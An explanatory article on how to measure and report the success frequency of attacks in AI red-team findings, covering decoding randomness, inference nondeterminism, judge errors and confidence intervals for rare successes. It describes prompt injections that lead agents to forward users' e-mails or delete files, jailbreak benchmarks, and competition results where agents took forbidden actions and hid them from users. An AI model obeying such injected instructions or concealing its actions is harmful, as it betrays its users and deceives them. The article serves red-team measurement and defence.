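# Attack success frequency in AI red-team findings: how to report it, and why attacks that work only sometimes matter for triage

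## Red-team findings and why the same attack does not always work

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws before malicious attackers do. The term comes from military exercises, in which a "red" team plays the enemy, and people working in computer security adopted it long before AI developers did. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition in the 2023 US Executive Order on AI: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". But according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope of the work, its structure or the criteria for assessing it. A red team can be a group of employees, a few hired specialists, several hundred strangers competing for prize money, or a program that writes attacks and tries them automatically.

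Many attacks on language models are pieces of text. A jailbreak is an input, typed by the attacker, that makes a model ignore its safety rules and produce something its developer has told it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content that an AI system will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a code file, and the system follows them against the user's interest. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection and traces it to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name, exploits a similar flaw.

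Prompt injection matters most for agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so its output can send a message or change a file.

### What a finding contains and who reads it

A red-team finding is a report that an attack made a particular system do something it should not. It names the system and its settings, describes the attack and what the system did, and states how often that happened. In an invented example, the e-mail finding, a red team places hidden text on a web page and asks an AI agent to read the page. The team does this 50 times, each time from a fresh start. In 4 of the 50 runs, the agent forwards one of the user's e-mails to an outside address, so the success frequency is 4 out of 50, or 8%.

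A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, has to decide that those 4 runs were successes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition that used two kinds of judge. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a model scored whether the agent's final reply concealed that action from the user.

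Findings go to people with different jobs. The developer's fix team wants to reproduce the failure and then fix it. A company that has built a product on the model needs to know whether its customers are exposed, and whether to restrict the agent's tools in the meantime. Bounty staff, who run programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, must decide whether a report is valid and what it is worth. Governments read findings too. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attack data on its own models, and gave the full data set to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its security measurements, and suggests that such results can help users compare models they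 might adopt for agents.

These readers are all used to software bugs that usually recur when someone repeats the steps that trigger them. The attack in the e-mail finding, however, fails 46 times in 50.

### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A piece of software called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set of scores for the next position. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called temperature, the probability of that token is

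$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, which are look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). Exponentiating the scores at a temperature of 1 and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Given the same customer message, a decoder that always takes the most probable token will look up the order every time, while one that samples from the distribution will deny the request in about 2 runs out of 100.

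Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution. With the same four scores, the probability of a denial is 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.9% at a temperature of 2, while the probability of looking up the order drops from 86.9% to 45.3%. Some decoders also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, and one that kept only the top three candidates in this example would never deny the request. A success frequency therefore depends on the settings as much as on the attack. If the red team behind the e-mail finding had run the agent at another temperature, it might have counted 1 success or 10.

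The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. In principle, someone who controls the model, software, hardware and input can therefore replay a run token for token. A tester using a commercial service does not control all of these, and Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers that offer a seed setting promise only their best effort at repeatability.

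Even at temperature zero, where the decoder takes the highest-scoring token, a model can give different outputs to the same prompt, so an attack may still work only sometimes. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) tested this with a harmless prompt. They asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

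Their explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the results of calculations, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of the token scores for a given prompt, and when two tokens are nearly tied, those digits determine which one scores higher.

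Engineers had often blamed this variation on parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this explanation is at best incomplete, since one matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on the same chip gave bit-for-bit identical results. More convincingly, all 1,000 of the model's outputs matched once the team swapped in routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. The new routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with the better version of them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, an engine for serving models. People who run their own servers can therefore use this option, but a red team attacking somebody else's hosted model cannot switch it on.

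Different texts can have the same outcome. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are practically the same answer, and an attack could fail in 80 different wordings. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, get closer to what a red team cares about because they scored success and failure. They ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks depending on the run, and across the agents, runs varied at least as much as they did at the models' recommended temperatures. A token-by-token comparison showed that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

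Testers who set the temperature to zero for tidiness may measure the wrong frequency for a product that runs at another setting. In one set-up from the same experiments, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 hardly changed. These were ordinary tasks, not attacks, but the mechanism is not specific to ordinary tasks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats numerical noise as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, so the noise could affect results at higher temperatures too.

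Agents add further variation. In a chat, a different token usually changes only the phrasing, but an agent's software treats the model's output as an action, and the result of that action becomes part of the next input. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two runs that share every token up to the name of a tool, after which one looks up an order and the other escalates a complaint. The two runs then have different information and may never converge.

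The agent's environment can also change between runs. Web pages change, databases update, or a request times out and the agent tries something else, and fixing the random seed prevents none of this. Scoring can vary too. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the judge is itself a model, it may give different verdicts when it samples again. The 8% in the e-mail finding is the combined effect of all these sources. The count alone does not separate them, but a first decision about the finding can be made without doing so.

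### Three percentages from one set of runs

People who report attack results use at least three different quantities, often under the same name.

The success frequency is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, for one fixed attack on one fixed system. It estimates the success probability, which is the long-run rate and can't be observed directly. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran 384 different attacks 50 times each against an application built on GPT-4o at temperature 1. Many of the attacks had success frequencies near zero, and another group had considerably higher ones.

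The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of successes across a whole set of attacks or harmful goals. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, an overall ASR of about 3.2%. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The organisers removed duplicate attacks against the same model and scenario before counting, so the 3.2% doesn't measure how often any one successful attack would work a second time.

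Success within k attempts, written ASR@k, is the share of goals or scenarios on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports results for five harmful tasks that an injection might make an agent perform. With the same agent and tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt at each task to 80% after 25.

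To compare all three, suppose the red team behind the e-mail finding also tried four other injections on the same agent, 50 times each.

| What the attack tries to make the agent do | Successes in 50 attempts | Success frequency | Any success in 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward a user's e-mail | 4 | 8% | yes |
| Send a meeting invitation to a stranger | 25 | 50% | yes |
| Delete a document | 1 | 2% | yes |
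| Place an order | 0 | 0% | no |
| Change a password | 0 | 0% | no |
| All five together | 30 of 250 | ASR: 12% | ASR@50: 3 of 5, or 60% |

The team could truthfully put 8%, 12% or 60% in the first line of its summary. The 8% covers only the e-mail attack. The 12% is an average over five attacks, and most of it comes from the meeting invitation, which is probably the least harmful of the five. CAISI criticizes its own 57% average for the same reason, since it combined sending a harmless e-mail with stealing a user's files, and success rates differed widely across the five tasks. The 60% is the share of goals an attacker reached at least once in 50 tries at each, and it would very likely have been lower with 5 tries.

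If the team had run each attack only once, it would have learned whether each of the five succeeded on that try, but not how often it succeeds. The meeting invitation would have had about an even chance of being recorded as a success. The e-mail attack would most likely have been recorded as a failure and might never have become a finding. Freenor and colleagues object to single tries in general for this reason, since a weak attack sometimes succeeds on its one attempt and a strong one sometimes fails.

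### "It worked once" and "it worked 4 times in 50"

Suppose the fix team receives the e-mail finding as "hidden text on a web page made the agent forward an e-mail; it worked once". That could mean one success in one attempt, one success in 500, or a success on the last of 60 different wordings, each tried once. An engineer who wants to check the finding will probably run the attack again, and if the true success rate is near 8%, that run will fail about eleven times in twelve. After a failed run, the engineer may be tempted to close the report as not reproducible.

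If the reported result is "4 times in 50", the same failed run is unremarkable, because most runs should fail. The engineer knows to plan for dozens of attempts and can compare the count with a new one after a fix. The company using the model can also consider how often its agents read pages that strangers can edit, since an 8% success rate is a much bigger problem if they do so a million times a day than a few times a year. Fifty runs give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could be several percentage points higher or lower. But somebody else can check the count, whereas "it worked once" shows only that the attack can succeed under some conditions, at an unknown rate above zero.

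## What counts as an attempt and what counts as a success

Anyone who wants to check a count of 4 in 50 has to count the same way. In the e-mail finding, an attempt is one run from a fresh start. A team that defines an attempt differently could get a different percentage from the same logs. Suppose the page had failed to load in 10 of the 50 runs. The agent would not have seen the hidden text in those runs, so the team might drop them and report 4 out of 40, or 10%, instead of 8%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to follow a similar rule in a test of agents that use a web browser, where the success rate is a percentage of the attacks each model encountered.

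### What goes into the denominator

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attempt was one chat, in which a participant tried an attack on a model and saw how the agent responded. Judges scored the attack only if the participant submitted it, and participants submitted 67,634 of the 271,588 chats. The success rate was 3.2% across all chats and 12.8% across submissions. The rate among submissions is higher because participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. The 3.2% rate counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure, although no judge looked at it. This probably hid few successes, because participants were competing for $40,000 in prizes and had good reason to submit anything that worked.

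An attempt can also be a whole conversation, in which the attacker reads each refusal and tries something else. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives success rates of 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages, depending on the model, and 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations. The models' ranking also changed. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from about 18% to 73%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high single-message rate and the lowest conversation rate, about 8%. Giving the attacker more chances should not make any model do better in conversations, so the two tests probably also used attacks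 that differed in strength from model to model.

Jailbreak papers often use a third unit, the harmful goal, such as getting help with a phishing website. Like ASR@k, an attack success rate (ASR) counted in goals rises when researchers allow more tries at each goal.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of ASRs do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They liken an ASR to the survival rate in a drug trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that would not show that the new drug is better, because the two rates, even if accurate, estimate different quantities.

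"Comparison Requires Valid Measurement" sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure the quantity it is supposed to measure (measurement validity). To make both conditions checkable, the paper asks testers to write down which responses count as successes, what wider population of harmful goals the test goals represent, and what the attacker may know, use and try. It exempts red teaming that only sets out to show that a failure can happen.

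A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, on Llama 2 13B Chat, and 31% for GCG, an established method. The gap does not show which method is stronger, because the two methods had different numbers of tries at each request. With GCG, the model gave one final response to each harmful request, and a judge scored it. With Generation Exploitation, the model gave 392 responses to each request, 8 at each of 49 decoder settings. A scoring model then picked the most harmful-looking response, and the judge scored that one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

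Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of this experiment, with 49 responses per request at each temperature setting. A single response's average chance of success stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they also gave some requests that had practically never worked a small chance of success, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

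They also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, the best method reached 88% on a model from the same family with about 50 tries per request, while a single plain try succeeded on only 31%. The two studies did not use identical judges, and 2 is a very high temperature, so plain repetition may not really match the best jailbreak. But a paper that introduces a new jailbreak and allows it 50 tries should also report what 50 plain tries achieve.

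*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that two attacks swapped rank when both got the same response limit. In the main comparison on the open model Vicuna, the rewriting attack generated up to 25 responses per goal and succeeded on 64% of goals, while the DeepInception attack got a single response and succeeded on 32%. When both were limited to five responses, rewriting dropped to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The new limit also cut rewriting's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

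### Scoring each attack over repeated runs

Freenor and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calculating a separate success frequency for each attack from its 50 runs. The average of those frequencies approaches the rate a team would get by trying each attack once, so a single try per attack is enough if the team needs only the average.

However, trying each attack once does not show how success rates differ between attacks. Suppose one set has 100 attacks that each work 10% of the time, and another has 10 attacks that always work and 90 that never do. Trying every attack once would give about 10 successes in either set. The team fixing the vulnerabilities would want to know which set it had, because in the second case it could concentrate on the 10 attacks that always work.

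To test whether the extra information was useful, Freenor and colleagues gave a model pairs of similar attacks, one stronger and one weaker, and had it use the contrast to improve the program that wrote the attacks. The program improved more when the labels came from 50 runs per attack than when they came from a single run. But running 384 attacks 50 times each took 19,200 runs, enough to try 19,200 different attacks once, which a team looking for unknown flaws might prefer. GPT-4o played attacker, target and judge, all at temperature 1, so some of the variation across an attack's 50 runs may come from the judge rather than the target.

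The competition organisers faced the same trade-off and chose breadth over repeated runs. When they later reran a selection of successful attacks, many failed even against the model where they had first succeeded. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Dziemian and colleagues say several runs per attack would give more stable results but were impractical in a competition of that size.

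### Five percentages for one model

Participants in the competition broke Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the 13 models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that also hosted the competition, a single attack broke the model 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts broke it 63% of the time. At least three other percentages are available for this model.

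| Test | What the percentage is a share of | Rate for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | All attempts by all participants | 0.5% |
| Rerun after the competition | 2,679 attacks that had already broken at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Single attempts with strong attacks | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's browser test, without extra safeguards | Attacks the model encountered | 8.0% |
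| Competition | Scenarios in which any attack succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) |

The 0.5% and the 4.7% can both be right because the attacks were different. The 12,000 attempts in the competition include beginners' guesses and everything participants tried before finding an attack that worked. The benchmark starts from attacks that The Decoder describes as "very strong", so it leaves out most of the failures.

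The rerun after the competition comes close to isolating this effect because it used the same scenarios. The success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% across all competition attempts to 2.5% in the rerun, which used only attacks that had already worked somewhere. The rate also depended on which model the attacks had worked on before. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5, but more than 10% of those that had worked on its sibling, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did. A benchmark built from attacks on highly vulnerable models would therefore have made Opus 4.5 look almost invulnerable.

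A company worried about skilled attackers should give more weight to the rates for strong attacks, since the 0.5% depends heavily on how many bad ideas participants tried for each good one. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers often would not have this information. The ranking of models is more reliable, because most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate.

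Identical success rates can mislead when they come from different tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports single-attempt rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5 on one prompt-injection benchmark. The Opus 4.8 rate matches the competition figure for Opus 4.5, but the tests were different, so the match doesn't show that Anthropic made no progress between those two versions. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is much safer because both rates come from the same benchmark.

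As Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and changing any of the last four changes the number even when the model stays the same. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, agrees with Chouldechova and colleagues' criticisms but not with the conclusion some people draw, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A benchmark can still support a claim about the particular combination it tested.

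### Who decides that an attack worked

The scoring rule determines the numerator, even in the e-mail finding, where the agent either forwards an e-mail or doesn't. Suppose that in one of the 4 successful runs the agent forwarded the e-mail and then told the user what it had done. Most of the competition's scenarios would have counted that run as a failure, because the reply did not conceal the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action about 16% of the time, and about 53% of those cases also passed the concealment check, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. A company that cares about the action whether or not the user finds out would need the 16% figure.

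A test can also count harmless behaviour as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one request and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of those successes were probably models answering acceptable questions.

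Even with suitable requests, the choice of judge can greatly change the result. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, without changing the wording or adding a jailbreak. They counted a request as a success if at least one of its 100 responses passed the judge. A check for common refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave 50%. One of the researchers read responses and put the rate at about 42%, though by informal, subjective criteria.

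The 100% means only that every request had at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text that contained a few words from the request. With 100 responses per request, even a judge that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless responses would flag at least one response for about 63% of requests that never produced anything harmful, assuming its mistakes were independent.

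The same problem appears in their main comparison, where one attack translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Across three models, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under the refusal-phrase check and in 4 of 150 under the language-model judge. In many of the apparent successes on Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English. The language-model judge was not always the strictest, though: for DeepInception, it found 56 successes in 150 cases, while the classifier found none. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the judges against independent labels, so their results show how far the judges disagree but not which one was right.

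A judge can also give different verdicts on the same output. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, tested judges whose verdicts are sampled at random, as described earlier for model outputs. They compared the usual practice of taking one verdict with a rule that counts a success only if ten verdicts in a row are "harmful". The ASR was 12 to 24 percentage points lower under the ten-verdict rule, and they conclude that single verdicts inflate published rates by that much. The two rules gave identical rates when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so the difference came entirely from randomness in the judge.

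But their ten-verdict rule is strict. A judge that recognises a harmful response 90% of the time, independently on each try, would get all ten verdicts right only 35% of the time. Part of the 12 to 24 points may therefore be real successes that the rule excluded, and a majority vote would have been a fairer comparison. The same caution applies to the largest effect Monteuuis and colleagues report, 54 points. Their introduction describes it as inflation of the single-verdict rate, but their results section reports it as a drop under the ten-verdict rule, from 86% with the judge at temperature zero to 32% at temperature 1. Setting the judge's temperature to zero is still sensible because it makes verdicts far more repeatable, but a judge that wrongly flags a response at temperature zero will probably do so every time.

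### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe how often a judge is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and specificity is the share of real failures that it correctly rejects. If $p$ is the true success probability, the rate that the judge will report on average is

$$\text{observed rate} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

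Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The observed rate is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, where the first term covers real successes and the second covers false alarms. That is about 2.9%, nearly three times the true value. In 10,000 attempts, the judge would on average count 90 real successes and 198 false alarms.

| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
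|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real failures | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 98% of the time, but more than two thirds of the successes it reports are false alarms. Failures outnumber successes by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on failures produces more false alarms than there are real successes. If the attack worked half the time, the same judge would report a 46% success rate, and about 98% of its reported successes would be real.

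A team that knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can run the calculation backwards:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%, which matches the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

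To get the two error rates, people have to label a sample of transcripts separately for each system they compare and check the judge's labels against their own. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two systems both fail in exactly half of the attempts and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system. As evidence that this can happen in practice, they cite earlier research in which two common judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. A fix that changes the style of a model's refusals could therefore change the judge's error rate, making the attack success rate appear to change when it hasn't.

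The correction is unreliable when successes are rare. Suppose the team in the example isn't sure whether the judge's specificity is 97%, 98% or 99%. The corrected success probability would then be −0.1%, 1% or 2.1%, so the attack might never work or might work twice as often as the team thought. For the attack that works half the time, the same uncertainty moves the corrected value only between about 49% and 51%. Estimating specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point would take thousands of labelled failures, because the estimate has sampling error.

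It is usually easier to read every transcript that the judge reports as a success. In the example, a careful reader would go through 288 transcripts, discard the 198 false alarms and keep the 90 real successes. The resulting rate of 0.9% would be slightly too low because the judge missed 10 successes among the 9,712 unread transcripts. Those would be much harder to find, since a random sample of 500 unread transcripts would more likely than not contain none of them. The team can report 0.9% as a probable underestimate, which is much better than reporting the judge's 2.9%.

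With only 50 attempts, there is little excuse for not reading the transcripts. The document-deletion attack from the earlier comparison succeeded once in 50 attempts. If a judge with a specificity of 98% had scored them, there would be a 64% chance of at least one reported success even if the attack never worked. The e-mail attack, with 4 reported successes in 50, is very probably real, because the chance of four or more false alarms is only about 2%. But one of those 4 could still be a mistake, which would lower the success frequency from 8% to 6%, and reading four transcripts takes a few minutes.

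## How precisely a number of runs fixes the frequency

Even if a careful reader confirms that all 4 successes in the e-mail finding were real, the 8% is only an estimate of the long-run rate. Another 50 runs with the same page, agent and settings might produce 2 successes, or 7. The likely error in the estimate depends mainly on the number of runs, and analysts usually calculate it by treating each run as the toss of a biased coin.

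### Runs as independent trials

The coin-toss model assumes that every run has the same success probability $p$ and that the outcome of one run does not affect another. The number of successes $k$ in $n$ runs then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The first factor is the number of ways to arrange $k$ successes among $n$ runs. If the true rate is 8%, a team that does 50 runs will count exactly 4 successes only about 20% of the time, and between 1 and 8 about 97% of the time. About 1.5% of the time it will count none, and would probably drop the attack.

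Nguyen and colleagues make the same two assumptions in their calculations about repeated jailbreaks, but real tests can violate both. An agent that keeps a memory between runs may behave differently once it has seen the page. If the developer updates the model halfway through the test, the count mixes two rates. The turns of a conversation are also not independent if the attacker adapts to each refusal. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats such an adaptive attack as a single trial.

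A team can prevent most of these problems by starting every run afresh and keeping the model version fixed. It should also log when each success happened. If all 4 successes came in the last 10 of the 50 runs, something probably changed, because a constant rate would put all 4 there only about once in 1,000 times.

### The interval for 4 successes in 50

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. The exact version is the Clopper–Pearson interval, after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which a team would see 4 or more successes in 50 only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which the team would see 4 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. In general,

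$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

Statistical software solves these equations with one line of code. For 4 successes in 50, the limits are 2.2% and 19.2%, so the true rate could be about a quarter of the reported 8% or more than twice that rate.

The "95%" in "95% confidence interval" describes the method. If many teams each tested an attack and calculated an exact interval, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread the figure as a 95% chance that one particular interval contains the true rate.

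The Wilson interval, from 1927, is simpler because it has a formula. It contains every rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed frequency, where the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed frequency and $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the e-mail finding, this gives 3.2% to 18.8%. The difference from the exact interval hardly matters for triage, since both intervals are roughly 3% to 19%.

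Both intervals account only for sampling variation, which Chouldechova and colleagues stress is a separate problem from measuring the wrong thing. A biased judge or an unrealistic test page could make the measured frequency wrong without widening the interval.

### Why the usual error bars fail for rare attacks

The error bars in most textbooks come from a normal approximation:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

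They rest on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended them for language model evaluations, most of which had no error bars at the time. His examples mostly have thousands of questions. A red team that has run one attack 50 times has far fewer results, and the table shows the difference this makes.

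| Successes in 50 runs | Exact interval | Wilson interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 0.05% to 10.6% | 0.4% to 10.5% | −1.9% to 5.9% |
| 4 | 2.2% to 19.2% | 3.2% to 18.8% | 0.5% to 15.5% |
| 25 | 35.5% to 64.5% | 36.6% to 63.4% | 36.1% to 63.9% |

At 25 successes, the three methods nearly agree. At 1 success, the normal approximation's interval includes negative rates, which are impossible, and its upper limit is far too low. At 0 successes, the interval has zero width, which would mean that 50 failures prove the attack never works. This happens because the approximation calculates the standard error from the observed frequency, so both are zero. The Wilson interval avoids this by using the candidate rate $p$ instead.

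In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates and counted how often intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate. With 100 questions per test, the "95%" intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely before the test. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of those over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary.

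At low success rates, the normal interval falls further short of 95% coverage than the simulation's 92.5% suggests. The simulation drew its true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so most of them were far from zero, where the normal approximation works best. For an attack with a true rate of 2% and 50 runs, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time. Nearly all the misses are tests with no successes, which happen 36% of the time. In the same case, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time and the exact interval 98%.

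Bowyer and colleagues argue that the better methods are as easy to use as the normal approximation and no worse with large samples. They accept that the approximation is fine when the sample is large enough, but point out that nobody can easily tell in advance how large that is. Their argument seems decisive for red-team findings, since the interesting attacks are often rare. A team that worries most about underestimating an attack can use the exact interval and accept that it will be wider.

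### What zero successes can rule out

In the earlier comparison of five attacks, the attempts to place an order and to change a password each failed all 50 times. Reporting their success rates as "0%" could be misleading, because an attack with a true success rate of 1% fails 50 times in a row about 61% of the time.

To find out which rates the zeros rule out, the team can look for the rate at which an unbroken run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

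$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 100 runs with no successes, the 95% upper bound is about 3/100, or 3%.

| Result | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.3% |

These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval, like those in the previous table, puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n. Either convention is acceptable if it is named in the report.

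A "0%" without the number of runs could therefore describe an attack that works a quarter of the time or one that works less than once in 300 runs. Some papers in other fields of AI avoid this problem by reporting intervals. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on training robots, gives a Wilson interval for every possible result out of 10 trials, including 0% to 28% for no successes. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors in model outputs, reports a failure rate of 0.0% with an interval of 0.0% to 2.1%, from about 180 prompts.

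The team also can't be sure that placing an order is harder to trigger than forwarding an e-mail, even though the first attack succeeded in 0 of 50 runs and the second in 4 of 50. If the two attacks had the same true success rate and produced 4 successes between them, all 4 would come from the same attack about 12% of the time.

The bound also applies only to whatever the team repeated. If it tried 100 different attacks once each and all failed, the average success rate across attacks of that kind is probably below 3%, but a few untried attacks could still work every time.

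### Sample sizes in published safety tests

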